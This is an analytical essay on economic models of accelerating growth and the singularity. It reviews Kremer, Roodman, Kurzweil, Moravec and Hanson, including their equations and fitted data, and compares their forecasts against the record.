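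In a 2006 book on the mathematics of the "World System", the Russian historian and anthropologist Andrey Korotayev, with Artemy Malkov and Daria Khaltourina, let income rise above subsistence, which Kremer's simple model does not. If population and this surplus per person both grow in proportion to 1/(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the critical date, then total surplus, their product, grows in proportion to 1/(t₀ − t)², and output grows faster than population. A later version of the model adds literacy, which reduces births, so growth slows and no longer reaches infinity.

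In a 2018 article for the Journal of Big History, Korotayev fitted von Foerster's type of curve to two lists of turning points in the history of life and technology, and found critical dates of 2027 and 2029. He concluded that these years probably mark an inflection, after which the pace of change slows. Such fits depend on who picks the turning points, and people remember recent ones best. But his reading shows that someone can accept the curve and its critical date and still expect change to slow afterwards.

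### Births, guesswork and jumps

The strongest evidence against all these curves is the demographic transition, the shift from large families to small ones as countries grow richer. Kremer included it in the fuller version of his model. Population cannot adjust instantly, so when technology improves fast enough, income grows faster than population. Above a certain income, people choose to have fewer children. Output keeps rising, but it no longer increases the population or, therefore, the number of inventors. In Kremer's account, prosperity slows growth, whereas the pessimists of von Foerster's day expected famine or environmental collapse.

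Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth uses the same break to explain why world output accelerated for ten thousand years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for the last 150. Growth accelerated while higher output could increase labour, capital and technology together. Once higher output stopped producing more workers, the leading economies settled into steady growth. If this is right, the past acceleration was real, but the curve cannot be used to date a future singularity.

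The early data are also weak. Historians have Roman and Chinese censuses, but for earlier periods they rely on archaeology and inference. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures Kremer mostly used, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer's main series gives a population of 7 million for 4000 BC, while an alternative series in his appendix gives 86.5 million. Estimates of early output are weaker still. A typical one multiplies a guessed population by a subsistence income of $400 a year, so for most of history the output series is the population series multiplied by a constant. Johansen and Sornette found the same critical date in both series partly because the output estimates were derived from population.

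Kremer reasonably replied that an estimate for the Stone Age may be several times too high or too low, but growth was so close to zero then that the error in the growth rate is tiny. Random errors would also tend to hide his result, since an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too high. This establishes that growth is much faster now than in the distant past, but not that it rose smoothly in between.

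Garfinkel (2020) pressed that point in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a long essay for the effective altruism community, many of whose members saw the accelerating curve as a reason to expect another acceleration. History might instead consist of a few separate jumps, above all farming and industry, with no general tendency for growth to rise in between. Averages calculated from Kremer's table show why this is hard to settle.

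| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–200 BC | 50 | 0.14% |
| 200 BC–AD 1000 | 150 | 0.05% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 | 0.18% |
| 1700–1800 | 610 | 0.39% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 | 0.87% |
| 1950–1980 | 2,516 | 1.90% |

From 1500 onwards, growth rises with population in every row, but before 1500 the smallest population grew fastest. Kremer noticed signs of a break around 200 BC, which he thought might reflect the settling of new land or might be chance. He also noticed signs of a break around 1800 when he left out the most recent decades. Much of the evidence for a smooth curve therefore comes from the last five centuries, and a jump in growth with industrialization would explain that period about as well.

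A commenter on Garfinkel's essay objected that its test was too strict. In Kremer's model, growth is proportional to size raised to the power 1. The commenter estimated a power of about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, and any power above zero still leads to an infinity. The mathematics is correct, but a positive power does not distinguish a smooth rise from a series of jumps, because jumps to ever higher growth rates would also produce one. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, called the accelerating pattern a reasonable though ambiguous fit to the past, which seems about right.

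### Roodman's random histories

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, an adviser at Open Philanthropy, tried to improve the curve by adding chance to it. A plague leaves fewer people to invent things, so its effects last, but earlier fits treated the Black Death and the fall of Rome as errors around a smooth line. Roodman borrowed the mathematics that financial economists use for share prices, in which random shocks occur continuously and growth continues from the level each shock leaves. He also tracked world output instead of population, because he thought it a better guide to the capacity to innovate.

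His output data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. After fitting the equation, he simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the start of the data and 10,000 futures from 2019. He had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible rather than inevitable, but it made almost no difference. Starting from 2019, the probability of never reaching infinity was 1 in 10^69, and the median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

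The actual path of output lies mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, but this is weak evidence for the model because Roodman had fitted it to the same path. A harder test is to fit it only to the data before a given year and see how well it predicts the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Output therefore grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model can easily explain, which supports the people who see jumps in growth. The four observations since 1990 were all low in the range of predictions, so output has grown more slowly in recent decades than the model would suggest.

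The model's median projection for growth in 2020 was about 7 percent, well above the recent rate. World output doubled from 2000 to 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year. In the simulations that start in 10,000 BC, the median year in which output reaches infinity is 1527.

Roodman reported these failures himself and did not offer 2047 as a forecast. In the technical draft behind the essay, Roodman (2020) took the fit more as a sign that the human system is unstable than as a sign that growth is bound to keep rising. The median is still 2047 in Roodman (2026), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. There he presents the model as an outside view, a historical base rate to weigh against the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less as populations stop growing and poorer countries catch up. He adds that growth theory explains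 acceleration more easily than it explains a constant rate, which is a good reason not to treat steady growth as the natural state of an economy. But a base rate is reliable only to the extent that the future resembles the past, and the fall in births is a known difference between them.

### Machines in place of children

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) asked why population had stopped following von Foerster's curve. He argued that for most of history, societies used extra output to support more people, some of whom had new ideas. Around 1960, this link between output and population began to fail. Industrial machinery had made up for some of the loss, but it could not produce new ideas. Alexander suggested that AI might turn money directly into researchers and so return growth to its earlier path.

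In Kremer's equation, technology grows at a constant rate at best if the number of inventors is fixed. If machines could do research as well as people, and society spent a constant share of its output on them at a constant price, each doubling of output would double the number of machine researchers. Once they outnumbered human researchers, each doubling would also roughly double the growth rate of technology. Higher output would again lead to more researchers, as it did when it supported a larger population. Solomonoff's model lacked this link because it assumed a fixed budget.

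In 2001, Johansen and Sornette worked out a condition under which technology and capital both reach infinity at a finite date with a constant population, although they did not apply it to AI. Capital here means the equipment used in research. If θ measures how strongly existing technology helps to produce more technology, and β measures how strongly capital does, the condition is that θ + β is above 1. With θ at 0.5, technology alone would improve ever more slowly in percentage terms, but if β is 0.6, the sum is 1.1 and the condition is met. When people do nearly all the thinking, β is small, since a laboratory with twice the equipment and the same staff does not make twice as many discoveries. Machines that do the thinking would raise β, and economists have since built growth models in which research is partly or wholly automated.

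The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the historical curves can't be used to date a singularity driven by machines. They describe a feedback loop that ran through births, at a speed set by how quickly families grow. The speed of a loop through machines would depend on the cost of computing and how much of research the machines can do, and ten thousand years of population estimates contain neither number. Roodman's date of 2047 assumes that the loop never broke. If machines close the loop again, the approach to infinite growth starts in that year and proceeds at a different pace.

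## Kurzweil's single law for technology and the economy, 1999 to 2024

The inventor Ray Kurzweil traced the improvement of computers and the growth of the economy to one law, which he thought had operated since the first living cells. He had founded companies that sold machines that read print and recognised speech, and he wrote for the general public. He named this law the "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) set out equations for it and applied it to productivity, interest rates and share prices.

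The essay's early readers included the Extropians, an email group whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology. They quoted it in early 2001 under the subject line *Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a reassessment by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes Kurzweil as a key influence on Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. It found no economist among the people he thanked in his two later books on the singularity.

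### How returns accelerate

Kurzweil bases his law on the observation that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which speeds it up further. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, so its progress follows an S-curve that starts slowly, rises steeply and then levels off. A new method then takes over, and the overall improvement continues.

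Kurzweil's main evidence was the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, which he compared across 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits. Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, described only the fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

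To turn this into an equation, let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and N its spending on computing. Kurzweil assumed that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and that using computers adds to W:

dW/dt = c × N × W

where c is a constant. If N never changes, W grows exponentially, which gives an ordinary Moore's Law. Kurzweil let N grow exponentially too. The percentage growth rate of W, which is c × N, then also grows exponentially. He called this double exponential growth. (The solution he printed contains a slip, since it multiplies out to a growth rate that rises only in a straight line, but his assumptions do give a double exponential.)

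### From computing power to income

Kurzweil argued that technical improvement raises output per worker, which over time determines how much people earn. Research is itself work, so he argued that AI able to do it would speed up technical improvement and make incomes grow faster and faster. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use some of that time to make themselves even faster.

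Kurzweil treated the economy as both an effect and a cause of technology. "The primary force driving technology is economic imperative", he wrote. He cited his own speech-recognition company, where each more intelligent version of the product increased sales. The previous version would sell for perhaps a quarter of the latest one's price, and the company couldn't give away the one before that. Some rivals that fell behind went out of business. He concluded that stopping the progress of intelligent machines would require repealing capitalism.

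This is Vinge's argument about competition, with a commercial example instead of the arms race. Kurzweil added that venture capital for high technology had risen from just over $1 billion in 1995 to about $15 billion in 1999. These figures come from the dot-com boom, and such investment collapsed soon after the essay appeared, so they are a poor guide to how fast N grows.

Kurzweil also says that profits from better computers pay for more computing. His equation includes only part of this loop, because spending on computing, N, grows at a set rate regardless of what the computers earn. If spending instead rose in proportion to W, the right-hand side would contain W², and W would reach infinity at a finite date.

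The first step is the weakest, as Hanson's example of word processors suggests. FAI makes the related objection that many new technologies seem to reduce productivity at first.

Kurzweil was also unclear about what accelerates. He wrote that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. A savings account that grows at a steady 7 percent a year could fit that description, because the yearly interest doubles about every ten years while the percentage growth rate stays the same. But he made a much stronger claim about the economy, that the underlying rate of growth would itself double about every decade. His own data on computing don't support anything so fast, since in the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines, the percentage growth rate of computing power takes about 57 years to double.

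### Faster than exponential, with and without an infinity

Like Solomonoff, Kurzweil did not think anything would reach infinity. In his 2001 essay, the singularity is a nearly vertical stretch of a curve whose growth rate stays finite. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that the metaphor refers to the event horizon around a black hole, which is hard to see past, not to the infinite point inside.

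Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, arrived at an infinity from similar materials. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, V, so that V = exp(W). When a constant number of people do the research, knowledge grows at a steady rate,

dW/dt = 1

and V = exp(t), another ordinary Moore's Law. When computers do the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

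dW/dt = V = exp(W)

The solution is V = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced these with a single equation,

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

with x = 1 at the start. Its solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which reaches infinity at t = n. This is the hyperbolic equation used earlier, with r written as (n+1)/n. Moravec wrote that he had been surprised to find that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity.

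Ord reports that Moravec also found that the machines need not improve exponentially, because a quadratic speed-up is sufficient, though a linear one is not. Suppose the first generation takes a year to design its successor. If the nth generation works n² times as fast, the design times in years are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their total never exceeds about 1.64 years, however many generations there are. If it works only n times as fast, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

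In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil preferred growth in proportion to A × log A. According to Ord, he explained the two factors separately, with A standing for the number of researchers and log A for a modest rise in what each contributes as their number grows. He found it hard to explain how "infinite knowledge" could come from a finite world. The 2001 model leads to nearly the same place. If W and N both start at 1 and N grows at a rate g, some algebra turns it into

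dW/dt = W × (c + g × log W)

The table compares this equation with Moravec's. All the columns start at 1 and initially grow at 3 percent a year. In Kurzweil's column, spending also grows at 3 percent a year.

| Years | Plain exponential | Kurzweil | Moravec, exponent 1.5 | Moravec, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 60 | 6.05 | 156 | 100 | – |
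| 100 | 20.1 | 194 million | – | – |
| Reaches infinity | never | never | at 66.7 years | at 33.3 years |

For about 62 years, Kurzweil's curve is higher than Moravec's curve with an exponent of 1.5, although only Moravec's reaches infinity in a finite time. Someone living through those years could not tell from the level of technology which kind of growth was under way.

Kurzweil and Moravec differ about whether new knowledge adds to computing power or multiplies it. In Kurzweil's equation it adds, but he called this a conservative assumption and wrote that innovations generally multiply each other's effects. A faster circuit and a better processor design do combine in that way. If his equations had included this multiplication, computing power would have become infinite, as in Moravec's, even with constant spending. Neither man's equations include diminishing returns to research, which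 would slow the growth.

Readers noticed the omission at the time. *Re: Hans Moravec*, a message to the Extropians list in late 1999, quotes Hal Finney's objection that returns would diminish and that coordinating more and more computers would waste effort. It also criticizes such exercises for trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. The criticism seems fair, since Jones had published his equation for diminishing returns four years earlier.

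### The growth forecasts and the record

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected new computing to be about a billion times as powerful as all living human brains combined. The date depends on computing, so no particular growth rate of economic output would confirm or refute it. Yet in the same book he wrote that "the law of accelerating returns is fundamentally an economic theory".

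The economist Arnold Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, applied Kurzweil's claim to productivity, reasoning that if the pace of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should too. It would rise from 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005 to 7 percent in the decade to 2015 and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. By 2025, output per worker would increase more than sevenfold, and average income would go from $35,000 to over $250,000 in 2005 purchasing power. Kling's figures follow from what Kurzweil had said in 2001 about growth rates.

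The forecast looked less strange in 2005 than it does now. US productivity growth had averaged 1.6 percent a year from 1960 to 1992, then over 3 percent in the late 1990s and 3.8 percent from 2001 to 2004. Kling thought these figures were reasonably consistent with an acceleration, but he did not want the government to make pension and health commitments that depended on it.

| Claim | Outcome in the United States |
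|---|---|
| Growth can safely exceed 3.5 percent a year (2001) | From 2002 to 2024, annual growth did so only in 2004 and 2021 |
| The growth rate doubles about every decade (2001) | No lasting rise by 2024 |
| Recessions will probably be shallow and short (2001) | The 2001 recession was mild; the one that began in 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s |
| Share prices should triple as people accept the law, over several years (2001) | The S&P 500 fell by more than a third by October 2002 and tripled only in 2021 |
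| Income per person above $250,000 in 2025 (Kling's inference, 2005) | Output per person of about $70,000 |

The growth figures in the table come from FAI, which treats the 3.5 percent as a forecast for 2002 onwards. Kurzweil's wording is looser, since he was complaining that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, regarded 3.5 percent as the limit for growth, and he wrote that the economy was capable of more. FAI says he dropped the paragraph from later reprints, although it remains in the copy in his own online library. His claim that growth doubles every decade is a better test because it is less open to interpretation. It failed by a wide margin, with productivity growing by roughly 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019.

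To compare incomes, FAI sets output per person of $44,000 in 2005, in 2009 dollars, against about $70,000 today, but it doesn't give the second figure's base year. Some of the apparent 59 percent rise may therefore be inflation, and even the full 59 percent is far less than a sevenfold increase.

Nordhaus later devised more systematic tests for an approaching singularity. For its own simple check, FAI fitted a textbook statistical model to quarterly US growth since late 2020 and calculated the range of growth rates that the existing trend could easily produce through 2027. Growth at an annual rate of 10 percent in a single quarter would be far outside that range, whereas 5 percent would not.

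### Gains that the statistics miss

Kurzweil argued from the start that official figures understate growth. In 2001 he cited the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils, who estimated that improvements in quality had raised the value of existing goods by 1.5 percent a year for 20 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics allowed for only 0.5 percent, so true growth would have been about a percentage point higher than measured. Counting new kinds of products would widen the gap further.

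In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had fallen since the 1990s and called it a puzzle. Much of his explanation was that output statistics omit the value of digital products that are cheap or free. For example, a computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963 and added that amount to measured output, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds a few hundred dollars.

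He estimated the missing value from the time people spend on social media. American adults who used social media averaged 35 minutes a day on Facebook in 2020. Valued at the minimum wage, that time was worth $287 billion. The same method gives more than $1 trillion a year for all social media, compared with $36.1 billion in advertising revenue.

The gap in the statistics is real, since they were never meant to measure everything that people enjoy. But a trillion dollars was only about 5 percent of US output in 2020. If all of it had appeared over the previous 15 years, growth would have been about 0.3 percentage points a year higher, which is too little to make the growth rate double every decade. The method probably also overstates the gain. People who gave up an hour of television for an hour of Facebook gained only the difference in value between the two, and broadcast television was also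 free. To explain a slowdown, the missing value must also have grown faster than it did before, so understating growth by a constant percentage point would not explain one.

FAI explains the smartphone more simply, by proposing that people value each further increase in computing power less than the one before. It also points out that if AI's benefits reach people mainly as free services, as Kurzweil's defence implies, governments cannot tax them, and AI will not pay off the public debt as Kling had imagined. FAI adds that better games and entertainment may draw people away from paid work, as one study found for young men, so output could fall while people enjoyed themselves more.

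Turner, in *Capitalism in the Age of Robots*, agrees that many gains in consumption never appear in output statistics, but he expects low measured growth for two other reasons. Workers displaced by automation move into low-productivity jobs, and more effort goes into zero-sum competition. On his account, very rapid technical progress can coexist with slow economic growth indefinitely. That would be an odd result for Kurzweil's law, because the singularity could then arrive in computing without an economic singularity in Nordhaus's sense.

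### Slow adoption and S-curves

The economist Robert Gordon argued that computers and the internet had done less for living standards than electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine. Productivity growth revived for about eight years from the mid-1990s and then fell back, even though computers kept improving. This slowdown should not have happened if the law of accelerating returns governed the whole economy.

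Kurzweil's account of free digital services is one answer to Gordon, and Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, gave another on his website, The Technium. Kelly quoted Gordon's observation that the first two industrial revolutions took about a century to have their full effect, and counted the internet revolution as only in its twentieth year. The economics paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, which cites Kurzweil's 2045 date, favours delayed effects over mismeasurement as the main explanation for weak productivity growth.

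The delay explanation may well be right, but it is an awkward defence of Kurzweil, who claimed that the time between major changes halves every decade. A technology that takes as long to spread as electricity did is evidence against that claim. In another essay, Kling had suspected that the obstacle would be demand, because people might not want, or be able to absorb, ever faster change. He noted that many new gadgets already had a useful life of less than a year, according to a technology magazine.

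Theodore Modis, who forecasts with S-curves, objected to the shape of Kurzweil's curve. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalled that he had once thought he was the first to discover the subject, then found "a whole cult" around it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argued that every natural process that looks exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, and that US output had already stopped growing exponentially. He estimated that a quantity at the "knee", where Kurzweil expected growth to explode, has only about a tenfold increase left. On a standard S-curve, a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling has fallen 10 percent behind the exponential it started on, which is about when the bend becomes noticeable.

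Kurzweil had already answered this in 2001, saying that each technology follows an S-curve but the next one takes over, as had happened at least four times in computing. The evidence on computing favors him so far, because the computing power a dollar buys has risen far more than tenfold since Modis first wrote. His answer is less convincing for technology in general, where a successor doesn't always arrive. A commenter on LessWrong's review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* gave transport as an example. The Blackbird and Concorde, the fastest military and passenger aircraft, had both left service without faster replacements, and the speed record for a crewed aircraft dated from 1976. Unless computing can readily replace transport, housing and medical care, the sectors without a new S-curve will limit the growth of output even while computing follows Kurzweil's law.

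## Hanson's definition of the singularity as a jump in economic growth, 1998 to 2008

Robin Hanson started with economic growth, whereas Kurzweil started with computers and worked towards growth. Hanson defined the singularity as a jump in the growth rate of the whole economy, so a technology mattered to him only if it could produce such a jump. He had trained as a physicist and worked in the aerospace industry before he took a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1997. He used the methods of academic economics but announced his results on the Extropians' email list.

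### What a technology would have to do

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what it would take for the economy to grow as fast as computing power. Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person took about 35 years to double. He treated growth as a market for investment, in which technology supplies the projects and people supply the savings. A few projects pay extremely well and many barely pay, while people save more only for a higher return. Investment therefore stops when the next project would pay too little to attract more savings.

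In Hanson's "slow mode", human patience limits the rate of return. He put the rate at which people discount the future at about 3 percent a year, so a benefit loses half its value for every 23 years it is delayed. He thought evolution had set this rate, because a child lives a generation later and shares only half of a parent's genes. Savers accept returns not far above 3 percent, so better technology mostly leads them to save more. In the fast mode, people already save nearly as much as they can. The world's wealth then limits investment, and better projects raise both the rate of return and growth.

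Hanson's model comes down to three equations:

r = p + g

r = i × A

g + n = s × A

Here r is the return that savers receive, p is the discount rate, g is the growth of consumption per person and n is population growth. A is the full return on an investment, including benefits to other people, and i is the fraction of it that the investor keeps. The last term, s, is the fraction of the world's capital that goes into making more capital. Together the equations give total growth:

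g + n = s × (p − n)/(i − s)

Hanson's printed version omits n on the left, apparently by mistake. He set i at one half, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. For 1995, with p at 3 percent, n at 1.4 percent and s at 34 percent, growth is 3.4 percent a year. Growth rises to 14 percent if s is 45 percent, and to 78 percent if s is 49 percent. But with s at 49 percent, even the worst project that anyone undertakes must return 160 percent a year.

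Hanson thought this condition the hardest to meet. A technology can make some projects hugely profitable and still leave growth unchanged, because investors race to be first. Microsoft earned high returns from its position in operating systems, but many companies had spent heavily competing for that position, and their spending used up most of the excess return. To raise growth, a technology has to improve the worst projects too, and therefore almost every kind of capital. Anything it leaves unimproved becomes a bottleneck. Hanson wrote that even if generating electricity became almost free, the economy would at first gain little, because consumers pay mostly for its transport. Investments must also benefit outsiders on balance, and population growth must not double.

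Hanson doubted that any single technology could meet these conditions quickly, but thought that all new technologies together might do so by about 2150. Growth in the model becomes unlimited when s reaches i, so he calculated the ratio s/i as 13 percent in 1750, 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995, and extended the trend to 100 percent.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Hanson did not measure the ratio directly. He calculated it from growth rates, using his equations, in which it equals (g + n)/(g + p). As long as n is below p, the ratio can reach 100 percent only if g becomes infinite. Extending the line to 2150 therefore assumes a curve with a finite-time singularity, like von Foerster's. The line is based on four points, the earliest of which covers two countries. Falling births also lower the ratio. With g still at 2 percent and no population growth,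 it would be 40 percent.

### Hunting, farming and industry

In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) instead described history to the Extropians as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate. He gave the full account in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which he revised several times in 2000. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, credits him as the first to study output over such a long period, where earlier writers had studied population.

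Hanson took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest ones with newer figures, and fitted the resulting 54 data points in two ways. One fit sums four exponentially growing quantities. The other uses three, with an adjustable formula for how abruptly each takes over from the one before. The table gives the May 2000 results.

| Mode | Doubling time, four-mode fit | Became dominant | Doubling time, three-mode fit | Became dominant |
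|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the three-mode fit, an old economy x and a new economy y combine as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is ordinary addition. The changeover is sharper when a is higher and very gradual when a is near zero. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. He found the difference plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry.

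Every economy contains some activities that grow much faster than the whole. Usually they slow down as they run into the limits of the rest of the economy. Very rarely, Hanson suggested, one of them changes the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match it. Science may be an example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, a time when world output still took about a century to double. If science was the new mode of growth, it was growing at the industrial rate long before total output was.

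Hanson also had to explain why the faster modes did not start earlier. The simplest theory he found was that each mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology, so it cannot begin until the old economy has grown enough to reach that minimum.

### From two jumps to the next one

In the four-mode fit, farming grew about 270 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 57 times as fast as farming. Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article rounds these to 250 and 60. Applying the same speed-ups to an economy that doubles every 15 years gives

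15 years / 60 = 3 months

15 years / 250 = 3 weeks

If the next jump resembled the last two, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. The article gives "a week to a month", which does not follow from a 15-year doubling time. It would roughly follow from the 6.3-year doubling time in the three-mode fit, which implies nine days to five weeks.

The 54 data points contain only two jumps from one kind of economy to another, and the whole forecast is based on them. Hanson added a third jump by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, in which the largest brain size doubled about every 34 million years. He acknowledged that brain size is not comparable with economic output.

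The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the choice of fit. With the brain mode included, the four-mode fit gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, because the unnamed 58-year mode splits the industrial jump into two smaller ones. The three-mode fit, which Hanson preferred, gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. He called this estimate remarkably precise, but much of the precision comes from removing the 58-year mode, which widens the range.

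His forecasts changed as he revised the work.

| Source | Next doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Investment essay, March 1998 | no figure | about 2150 |
| First announcement of growth modes, June 1998 | one month to four years | within about 50 years |
| Machine intelligence paper, citing a 1998 version | one to two years | median about 2025 |
| Growth modes paper, May 2000 | as short as two weeks | within a century |
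| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | a week to a month | by about 2075, on one comparison |

In March 2000, Hanson announced the shorter doubling times in a post to the Extropians, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000). By December, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a growth mode with a doubling time of days (Hanson 2000), a claim better suited to evidence from two or three ratios.

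Hanson's dates are even less reliable. He assumed that each growth mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. Hunting had nine and farming seven, while industry had already had ten by 2008, so the next jump seemed overdue. He used the 16 doublings of brain size to get a date of 2075 for the jump, but six more doublings of industry at 15 years each would take until the 2090s. His median date of 2025 has passed with no such jump in world growth.

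### The data and the number of modes

The unnamed mode is an obvious weakness of the four-mode fit. Hanson thought it was there only because simple addition could not reproduce a slow changeover. Removing it creates another problem, because the three-mode fit implies that the old economy remained larger than the new one until about 2020. A reply on the Extropians list, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, asked whether this was consistent with the small share of Americans who still farmed. It also expressed doubt that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years and called 15 or 58 years more reasonable.

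In the May 2000 text, Hanson answers that "farming" and "industry" should not be taken literally. He argues that much of the economy outside agriculture must still belong to the old mode, and that the new mode may be something like science, with its networks of specialists. This preserves the fit but makes the modes harder to identify, because the part of a modern economy that still grows in the old way is harder to measure than the number of farmers.

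Hanson tested both fits by using only the data up to 1900 to predict growth in the twentieth century. Output actually grew 37-fold. The four-mode fit predicted 35-fold growth, and the three-mode fit, which he preferred, predicted 22-fold. The three-mode fit also put industry's takeover at about 2060 instead of 2020, although its estimate of industry's doubling time was almost the same, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his dates.

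World output doubled from 2000 to 2019. The four-mode fit implies that it should have grown to about 2.4 times its 2000 level, and the three-mode fit to about 2.7 times. Neither error is enormous, but the three-mode fit, which is the preferred one and the source of the forecast of two weeks, is again further off.

Hanson had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people 2 million years ago and about half a million at 750,000 BC. With the figure of about 4 million when farming began, they give much the same growth rate before and after 750,000 BC, as a single growth mode should. But intervals that long could hide large changes in the growth rate. In the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson conceded that the early data are "pretty poor" and proposed a test. If hunting was one mode, the capacity to support people should have grown fairly smoothly, apart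 from temporary disasters, so archaeological evidence that it grew unevenly would count against his model.

Hanson did not settle the statistical question of whether separate modes describe history better than one smooth acceleration. His fits had average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But each of his fits has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbolic curve has two or three, and extra flexibility always reduces the error. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* complained that Hanson, like most writers on the subject, had no systematic measure of how good a fit was.

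Hanson's general reply was that it would be foolish to expect every past pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore them. That is a fair reason to take another jump seriously, but it gives little support for a particular doubling time, because the four-mode fit to the same history also allows a doubling time of four years.

### Machines that help workers and then replace them

Hanson used a model to study what would cause the next jump, which the growth modes do not explain. He first announced the model in September 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998). The later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, is usually dated 2001.

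Machines had mostly raised wages, yet many computer scientists expected them to replace workers, and Hanson wanted to reconcile the two. Horses had experienced both effects, as carriages made them more useful before cars replaced them.

In the model, output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

This has the same form as the bakery's production function, with ordinary computers, M, counted separately from other capital, K. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines able to do the same work:

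L = H + U

At first, computers are too expensive to use as workers, so U is zero. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers are cheap enough, investors start to build them. People then compete with machines that anyone can buy, so wages fall as fast as computer prices and could drop below what a person needs to live on. People could still become richer if they owned a constant share of the capital.

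The growth rate in the model is

growth = (growth of A + α × growth of H + γ × rate of fall in computer prices)/(1 − β − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumed that general technology improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35 percent a year. Without machine workers, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. When machines do all the work, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ. The numerator becomes five times as large because 0.27 of production now depends on computers, which keep getting cheaper. The denominator falls from 0.48 to 0.23 because investors can now use extra output to make more workers. Together, these changes raise growth to 45 percent a year.

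| Case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years |
| Machines do all human work | 18 months |
| A fifth of labour's contribution stays exclusively human | 27 months |
| Machines do all human work, and α, β and γ are each 20 percent larger | under 6 months |

In the last case, Hanson lowered the growth rate of general technology so that the economy without machine workers would still grow at its usual rate.

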